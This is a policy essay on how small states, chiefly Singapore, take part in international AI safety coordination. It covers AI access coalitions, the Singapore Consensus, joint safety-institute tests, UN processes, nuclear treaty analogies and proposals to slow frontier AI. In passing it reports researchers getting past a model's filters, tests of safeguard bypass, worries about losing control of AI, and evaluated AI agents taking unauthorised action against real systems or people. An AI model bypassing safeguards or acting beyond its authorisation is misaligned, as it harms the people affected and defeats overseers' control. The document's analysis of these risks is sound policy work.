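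A separate statement on AI policy had 35 signatories by August. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) describes it as a commitment to pro-growth policies over strict regulation. A small state that signs it gives up some freedom to regulate the companies it depends on, or at least invites complaints from Washington if it regulates them.

Singapore's experience is the best evidence of how much membership helps. It was a founding member, but its users lost Fable 5 in June 2026 along with everyone else's. It signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November, and the American licence requirement for advanced chips bound for Singapore appeared four days later. Membership may still help when officials decide individual licences or draw up lists of trusted partners, but it prevented neither the loss of Fable 5 nor the licence requirement.

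Signing the San Francisco Declaration also hurts a country's standing in Beijing. *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, accused the signatories of building "an exclusive small circle" and politicising the supply chain. Singapore has tried to limit the damage by also joining the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China leads, and Kazakhstan is in both groups too. Neither group requires much of its members, so a country can belong to both. It would have to choose only if one of them began to offer guaranteed access on condition of leaving the other.

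## Small states in international AI safety coordination

Most coalitions that small states join are about getting AI, but many small states also want limits on it, because a frontier model can do harm far from the country that built it. In *Opening Speech by Minister Josephine Teo at the International Scientific Exchange* (2026), Singapore's digital minister named four dangers for her country: people losing trust in what they see online, cyberattacks, lost jobs, and reliance on systems that a country does not control and cannot fully inspect. She added that experts worry about loss of control, where people can no longer correct or shut down AI systems.

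The same government also wants to keep its access to AI. In *Remarks by Minister Josephine Teo at the Fireside Chat on AI*, Teo said Singapore has to remain a "trusted node", a place others are willing to trust with their technology. The two aims conflict when a limit on AI in effect restricts who may use it.

| Limit | Risk it lowers for Singapore | Who loses access |
|---|---|---|
| Slower training of new models | Misuse, accidents and loss of control | Everyone, for the same time |
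| Tests before any release | Misuse and accidents after release | Everyone except the developer, for the same time |
| Release to approved countries or firms only | Misuse by those left out | Countries without approval |
| An end to open-weight releases | Misuse of copies that nobody can recall | States that rely on open models as a fallback |

Suppose, as in the earlier examples, that the value of the best model doubles every year. After a three-month wait, users have a model worth 84% as much as the newest one. If everyone has to wait, a Singaporean bank and its New York rival both lose 16%. If only foreigners have to wait, the Singaporean bank falls 16% behind its rival, and Singapore still bears the risk of an accident with a model already running in America. A small state therefore has good reason to support limits on training or on all releases, and to oppose selective limits, such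 as most of those Washington imposed in 2026.

### Restraint in return for access

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and to let inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check their nuclear material. In return, they got a right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five countries that had tested a bomb before 1967 promised to negotiate disarmament. A similar treaty for AI might guarantee small states access to frontier models if they protect those models from theft and keep chips from being diverted.

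The comparison with nuclear nonproliferation fails because Sweden had worked on a bomb and could probably have built one, so its promise not to was worth something to other states, whereas Singapore cannot build a frontier model and gives up nothing by promising not to. The restraint that matters would have to come from the United States and China, which would also be the countries granting access to AI.

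Civilian and military uses are also harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to 3–5%, while a bomb needs about 90%, so an exporter can sell reactor fuel without selling bomb material. An AI model that finds software flaws for a bank's engineers can find the same flaws for a thief. Filters that block dangerous requests help, but researchers at Amazon got past Fable 5's filters within days of its release.

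Proposals for verifying AI agreements mostly concern computing power, because inspectors could count chips, which are large, expensive and concentrated in data centres. Inspectors can weigh uranium to verify nuclear agreements, but they cannot tell how many copies of an AI model exist.

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promised access to civilian nuclear technology to states that gave up nuclear weapons, but that promise was weak. In 1974 India, which had not signed the treaty, tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied. The exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their sales, even to countries that had signed. In 2008 the group exempted India from its main restriction, although India still had not signed, because the United States wanted India as a partner. A small state that kept every promise in an AI agreement would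 also have insecure access if it had nothing else the suppliers wanted.

### The Singapore Consensus

Singapore has put most of its effort into getting experts from rival countries to agree on what needs doing. On 26 April 2025 it brought together more than 100 researchers, company staff and officials from 11 countries. Eight scientists, including Yoshua Bengio of the Canadian institute Mila and two professors at Tsinghua University in Beijing, drafted *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), and the participants revised it over several rounds. The *Consensus* covers research on measuring a system's risks, building systems that behave as intended, and monitoring them after release.

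The most useful idea in Song and colleagues' paper is the "area of mutual interest", meaning safety research that a developer gains from sharing even with competitors. Boeing and Airbus compete for orders but share safety information, because passengers who fear flying will avoid both. Song and colleagues put some verification methods, risk management standards and tests for dangerous abilities in this category.

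The second meeting, in May 2026, had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, including people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, as well as Alibaba, Huawei, ByteDance and Ant Group. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026) moved research on how societies can withstand AI failures and misuse from a subtopic to one of four main areas, because the past year's incidents had shown that prevention alone is not enough. It also warned that developers now use AI to supervise other AI, so the people in charge may struggle to check the supervision.

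A companion report sets out ten principles for AI agents. One is least privilege, which means that an agent gets only the permissions its task requires. Another is that people must be able to interrupt an agent while it is working. For each principle, the report compares the rules and guidance of the United States, China, Singapore and the EU, which makes it a practical starting point for a common standard.

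The meetings have had a real but narrow effect. Few other forums in 2026 had Huawei and Anthropic staff contributing to the same document on how to keep AI under control. Teo reported that funders had offered to pay for some of the projects. But the Consensus covers only research, not policy, and commits no company or government to act. Bengio and colleagues concede that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. Those incentives depend on governments, and no government took part as a party. The 2026 contributors included staff of a research institute under China's industry ministry and of the British, Japanese and Korean safety institutes, but nobody from an American federal agency.

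### Joint tests with governments and developers

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, which test models and develop ways of testing them. In November 2024 ten members launched an international network of these institutes: Australia, Britain, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. China is not a member. The network has since dropped "safety" from its name and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science.

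Singapore has led some of the joint tests run by the international network of AI safety institutes. In one, the institutes gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including Malay, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered privacy, violent and non-violent crime, intellectual property and attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The safeguards worked better in some languages than in others, and an AI judge that marked the answers was also less reliable in some. In a 2025 exercise on AI agents, Singapore led the tests for fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led those for hacking.

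This is a sensible division of work, since developers have less reason to test in Malay than in English. But while anyone may test an open-weight model, an institute needs the developer's consent to examine the strongest closed models before release, and most institutes do not have it. Singapore, for example, could not test Mythos.

Singapore has since turned to the developers directly. On 12 June it agreed with Microsoft to exchange testing practices (Lee 2026, *Singapore, Microsoft to explore ways to test the safety of frontier AI*). In October Anthropic signed a memorandum and pledged technical exchanges with the government on evaluating its models (Koh 2026, *Anthropic to work with Singapore to evaluate AI models for safety*). This is the clearest case of a developer offering Singapore more than it had before. Anthropic announced it at the opening of its Singapore office, so commercial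 interest probably helped. Such a memorandum normally creates no legal duty, and an order like the one in June would stop Anthropic from showing a restricted model to Singaporean officials even if it wanted to.

### Balakrishnan's compact and the United Nations

In October 2026 Singapore's foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, called for a "new compact" between governments, technology companies and the wider international community. Chee (2026), in *Rules governing tech can't be monopolised by a handful of powerful states*, reports that he wanted common norms and a frank shared assessment of the risks, with small and developing countries taking part. Balakrishnan compared today's technology companies with the British and Dutch East India companies, which raised armies and governed territory. Singapore began as a trading post of the British company. He said that private firms again have more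 resources than most states, though he did not say that the new companies were the same as the old ones.

Balakrishnan is right that a company's decisions on safeguards and access have effects far beyond its home country. A compact with companies would cover those decisions, but it could not stop a producer state from overruling them. He set out no terms for one and named no companies. Singapore has been more specific about incidents. In September its senior minister of state, Tan Kiat How, told a forum on China that countries with different rules could still agree on evaluation, incident reporting and communication (Lee, 2026, *Countries can find common ground on AI safeguards, incident reporting*). OpenAI has said it backs Singapore's call for transparency about incidents. That is an easy promise to make, but a reporting system would give small states information they now lack.

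Small states have a vote at the United Nations. In August 2025 the General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarises the evidence on AI but does not recommend policies. The Dialogue is open to every member, and its first session is planned for Geneva in July 2026. At the launch, according to *Intervention by Minister Josephine Teo*, Singapore argued for rules based on science and offered small states more training. In February 2026 the Assembly approved the panel's members by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against.

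That vote shows that small states can create a UN body over American objections but cannot make American developers give it information. Balakrishnan's evidence for the UN is the working group on cyber security that Singapore chaired from 2021 to 2025, which reached agreement even though the United States, Russia and China all had to consent. But its norms are voluntary, and states have kept attacking one another's networks.

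### Brokers between the blocs

Tran (2026), in *Brokerage in the Black Box*, offers a theory of how states positioned between the United States and China could gain influence over AI rules. Nobody can fully explain why a large model gives a particular answer, and companies and governments have strong reasons to keep their models secret. Regulators therefore rely on procedures such as audits, certificates and documented tests, much as medicine regulators approve drugs based on trials before anyone fully understands how the drugs work. This shifts authority to whoever runs the procedures. The United States and China cannot credibly check each other's models or promises, so a capable third state that both trust could do the checking.

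Tran describes three strategies. South Korea delays commitments and keeps ties with both sides. Singapore works with different partners on different tasks and connects their rules, for instance by combining OECD principles, international technical standards and ASEAN data rules in one framework. India changes what the negotiations are about, for example by using its 2023 G20 presidency to put development on the agenda alongside security.

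The theory explains well why Singapore invests in testing. Teo announced a scheme to accredit private AI testers, because companies that want their systems tested do not know which testers to trust. If other governments accepted those accreditations, Singapore would have some influence over what counts as a safe system.

The evidence that brokers change what others do is weaker. Tran's best case is South Korea, which won exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix keep supplying American equipment to their factories in China. But South Korea makes most of the world's memory chips, so its leverage came from its market position rather than from brokering, and in 2025 the Trump administration signalled that it might withdraw the exemptions. For Singapore, Tran cites the country's cables, data centres and the consortia that have adopted its governance framework. None of these examples shows Washington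 or Beijing accepting a Singaporean certificate or changing a rule because of one. Tran does not claim to have a full causal theory.

Ireland offers better evidence that a small state can make a developer change its behavior. In June 2024, Meta postponed training its models on Europeans' Facebook and Instagram posts after Ireland's data protection regulator asked it to. It resumed in 2025, after changing how it informed users. In August 2024, X agreed in an Irish court to stop using some European posts to train its model Grok. Ireland has about 5.4 million people, but Meta and X have their European headquarters in Dublin, so the Irish regulator enforces EU law on them and can fine a company up to 4% of its worldwide sales. The Irish regulator had leverage because it was enforcing the rules of a market of 450 million people, which a Singaporean regulator cannot do.

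### How dependence complicates agreement

Reliance on foreign AI could make a safety agreement harder to reach in three ways. States that buy AI may weaken their own rules to keep access, states that build their own models instead add parties to the negotiation, and states may use lax rules to attract data centres.

In a study of twenty jurisdictions, Schwab and colleagues read 101 laws, codes and strategies and found 382 provisions on general-purpose AI, of which only 22% were binding. Of the twenty, only the EU legally requires model developers to evaluate their models. Eleven have set up a body to evaluate AI, but only the EU's can act on what it finds. Singapore has 27 provisions in 13 documents, covering every area in the study. Its guidance on generative AI recommends that companies report incidents above a certain severity but does not specify the threshold. Singapore also publishes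 testing methods but leaves it to others to use them.

Kenya and Nigeria depend on foreign AI at least as much as Singapore and have less to bargain with, yet they have drafted some of the strictest bills in the sample. South Korea relies on American protection and has enacted binding duties on developers. These cases suggest that fear of losing access to foreign AI may not explain Singapore's soft rules. Schwab and colleagues observed that jurisdictions with larger AI industries tend to prefer voluntary rules, but they leave open whether one causes the other. Governments plausibly soften their rules more to attract investment than to avoid being cut off. The Kenyan and Nigerian bills are weak evidence, though, because neither country has passed one, and pressure from Washington usually comes when a law is about to take effect.

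Small states could reduce the risk that AI developers leave by adopting the same safety test. Suppose a developer earns $50 million a year in each of five small countries, and meeting a new test would cost it $200 million a year. If only one country requires the test, the developer does better to leave that country. If all five require it and accept one another's results, the developer would lose $250 million a year by leaving, so it does better to comply. If each country writes its own test, the developer has reason to leave all five. *Singapore to advance AI agenda as Asean chair* (Goh, 2026) reports that Singapore will use its turn as ASEAN chair to align the region's approaches to AI governance, a necessary first step toward a shared test.

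Differing definitions are a practical obstacle to coordination. The EU presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. South Korea sets the threshold at 10²⁶ and adds two further conditions. Singapore's framework covers models that generate content and sets no threshold. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore face the EU's strictest duties but not South Korea's.

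A small state can also benefit from another jurisdiction's rules. Schwab and colleagues found only one relevant document in Switzerland, and the experts who checked their findings attributed this to the reach of the EU's AI Act. The extent of that reach is disputed. Some argue that a developer can sell the same model everywhere and write fuller documentation only for Europe. Others argue that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice change the model itself, so a company that signs the code also applies them to customers in Singapore.

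The second worry is that an agreement between a handful of American and Chinese developers would leave out the national models that other states are building. For now this matters little, because those models are small. Training Switzerland's Apertus, for example, took about a sixteenth of the 10²⁶ operations that South Korea and California use as the threshold for the most capable models, so a treaty with the same threshold would not cover it.

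Thresholds go out of date, however. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every eight months, as in the research cited earlier, then in 32 months, around August 2029, a training run the size of Apertus would match the ability that takes 10²⁶ operations today. To keep covering that level of ability, a treaty would then have to include states the size of Switzerland. An agreement could bring them in early, while they have little to give up, by letting them help set the threshold.

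Open-weight models are the harder part of this problem, because anyone can retrain a published model to remove its safeguards. Bengio and colleagues call the misuse of open models a shared international concern. Yet a ban on publishing strong models would remove the fallback that Singapore's outside option depends on. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) reports that China is moving towards keeping its most capable models closed and giving only approved users access. If the US and China agreed on such a policy for safety reasons, small states would be somewhat safer but much more dependent on the two powers. Small states have a strong interest in asking for guaranteed access in exchange, but the two powers would have little need to grant it.

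The third worry, about lax hosts, has a precedent in shipping. Owners can register a ship in almost any country, and Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands together register more than 40% of the world's tonnage, partly because they impose fewer requirements on owners. A state that offered cheap power and no oversight might attract AI training in the same way.

Lax hosting is less likely for AI than for shipping because advanced chips are much easier to trace than ships' paperwork and American licences come with conditions, as G42 found in the Emirates. The Emirates, the country with the most to offer a frontier developer, also addresses AI risk, with 32 provisions in the study by Schwab and colleagues. These include 10 of the sample's 24 bans that target a system's capabilities regardless of use. Only two of the 32 provisions are binding, and both apply in a financial free zone in Dubai.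 American licences now limit the risk of lax hosting, but they would not constrain a host with plenty of Chinese chips.

Since 1982, European ports have inspected foreign ships under a common agreement, whatever flag they fly, and detained unsafe ones. Countries that buy AI services could similarly ask where and how the developer trained and tested the model. They can do this together without the consent of the country that hosts the developer.

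### Proposals to slow the frontier

In 2026 the strongest calls for restraint came from inside the American industry. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. In September Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Elon Musk and the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed him.

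In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* proposed that American law require risk assessments and outside tests, put evaluators inside the laboratories and let the government block risky training. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies would write rules that suit themselves.

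For a small state, the waiting period is the most attractive part of Amodei's plan, because it slows the developer while customers can still use the new model. The power to block training would make an accident that harms Singapore less likely, but officials could also use it to hold back a model until another country gives way on trade. The plan is for an American law, so other countries would have no say in how officials use that power.

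Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days, mostly because other work continues. A delay by one company therefore achieves little unless its competitors also slow down.

The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments that companies signed with Trump on 29 September, is the closest thing so far to joint restraint. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later.

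The American and Chinese governments have also discussed talks on AI. Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May, and in July MacCarthy expected an official dialogue to begin around a conference in Shanghai that month, with information about risks as its first subject. The two countries were then restricting each other's models. To resolve this, MacCarthy proposed that a neutral technical body set standards for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control. Authorised auditors would test every model, including open Chinese ones, against these standards, and websites and cloud companies in the United States could host only models that had passed.

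| Process | American participants | Chinese participants | Small states | What it can impose on a developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore meetings | Scientists and companies | Scientists, companies and a state institute | Singapore hosts | Nothing |
| Network of safety institutes | Government | None | Singapore is a member | Nothing |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Government, which opposed the panel | Government | All may take part | Nothing |
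| White House Accord | Government and companies | None | None | Voluntary commitments with outside auditors |
| US–China talks | Government | Government | None | Whatever the two agree |
| Amodei's plan | Government and companies | None | None | Tests, waiting periods and blocked training |

Small states have a seat wherever the result binds nobody. They have none in the three processes that could change what a developer does.

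### What small states could host or verify

A small state might still earn a minor role in AI safety coordination by doing a job that large states need done. For example, from 2007 Norway and Britain worked on how an inspector could confirm that another country had dismantled a nuclear warhead without learning how it was built. They developed a device that measures the radiation from a sealed container and shows only a green or a red light. In a 2009 exercise, Norway played the nuclear power and Britain played the inspector.

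An AI treaty would be hard to verify because no developer will show a rival its model. Schwab and colleagues point to early work on special hardware and cryptography that could prove how much computing went into a training run without revealing the model's parameters. Singapore has engineers, laboratories and data centres run by companies from both blocs, so it could test such methods before either power has to rely on them. MacCarthy's neutral standards body would also need a host country. Possible hosts include Austria, where international nuclear inspectors are already based, and Switzerland, which is due to host the next big AI summit in 2027.

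Hosting tests also carries risks. In July 2026 Britain's AI Security Institute disclosed that AI agents had taken unauthorised action against real systems or people nineteen times in ten evaluation runs, according to Schwab and colleagues. A country with fewer specialists than Britain would have to contain the same agents. Outside evaluators also say developers give them days with a new model when they would want weeks.

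Small states could also collect reports of AI incidents across borders. Every reporting duty in the twenty-jurisdiction study requires one company or agency to report on its own systems. If the same model fails in a similar way in Singapore, Kenya and Chile, nobody is responsible for noticing. Half of the twenty jurisdictions have no reporting duty, and only three provisions in the sample set both a deadline and a penalty. Without a new treaty, Singapore could run a shared register and pass what it learns to the EU's AI Office, which can order a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market.

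### A binding agreement or rules for use

Some researchers think small states' work on AI safety coordination is far too modest. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* (Amadori et al., 2025) argues that, without an agreement, the United States and China will race for AI systems that would give one of them a decisive military advantage. It expects the race to end with one power dominating the rest, with a war that the losing side starts while it still can, or with AI that nobody controls. A state outside the race can ally with one of the powers, but its safety then depends on four things it cannot influence. Its ally has to win, avoid a devastating war, keep control of its own AI and respect the smaller state's independence afterwards. If each of these had an 80% chance, the chance of all four would be 41%, and at 90% each it would be 66%. The paper therefore concludes that states outside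 the race should work towards a binding international agreement that stops the most dangerous development.

Leicht doubts that they can secure such an agreement. As Schwab and colleagues summarize his argument, no international instrument can bind an American government that treats control over its own AI industry as a strategic necessity. Rules that apply beyond their own borders, such as the EU's data protection rules, succeeded when few politicians in Washington cared about the subject, but AI is now among the subjects they care about most. He advises governments outside the United States and China to regulate how people use AI in hospitals, banks and public offices. These governments already do, since most of the rules in the twenty-jurisdiction study apply to users, buyers and platforms.

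The disagreement depends partly on how dangerous the race is. Rules for hospitals would not prevent a war between the powers or the loss of control over an AI system in California. If those dangers are serious, Leicht's advice covers only the smaller risks, even if he is right about Washington. If they are unlikely, a small state that used up its goodwill pursuing a treaty would lose access and contracts for little benefit.

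It also depends on whether the US government can change its position. The evidence from 2026 is mixed. The heads of the leading American developers asked for a slowdown, which one would not have expected from Leicht's account, and the White House obtained commitments from them. But those commitments are voluntary and national, and the administration voted against a UN panel even though the panel has no binding authority.

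The history of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty suggests that small states can prepare the ground for an agreement even when they can't force major powers to accept it. Ireland first proposed a ban on the spread of nuclear weapons at the United Nations in 1958, and the General Assembly adopted its resolution unanimously in 1961. The treaty followed only in 1968, after the United States and the Soviet Union had concluded that it served them both, and Ireland was the first country to sign. Ireland could not have forced either power to accept the idea, but it had kept a detailed proposal under discussion for ten years. By Amodei's account, AI leaves much less time, so the definitions, tests and inspection methods would have to exist before the major powers decide that they want them.
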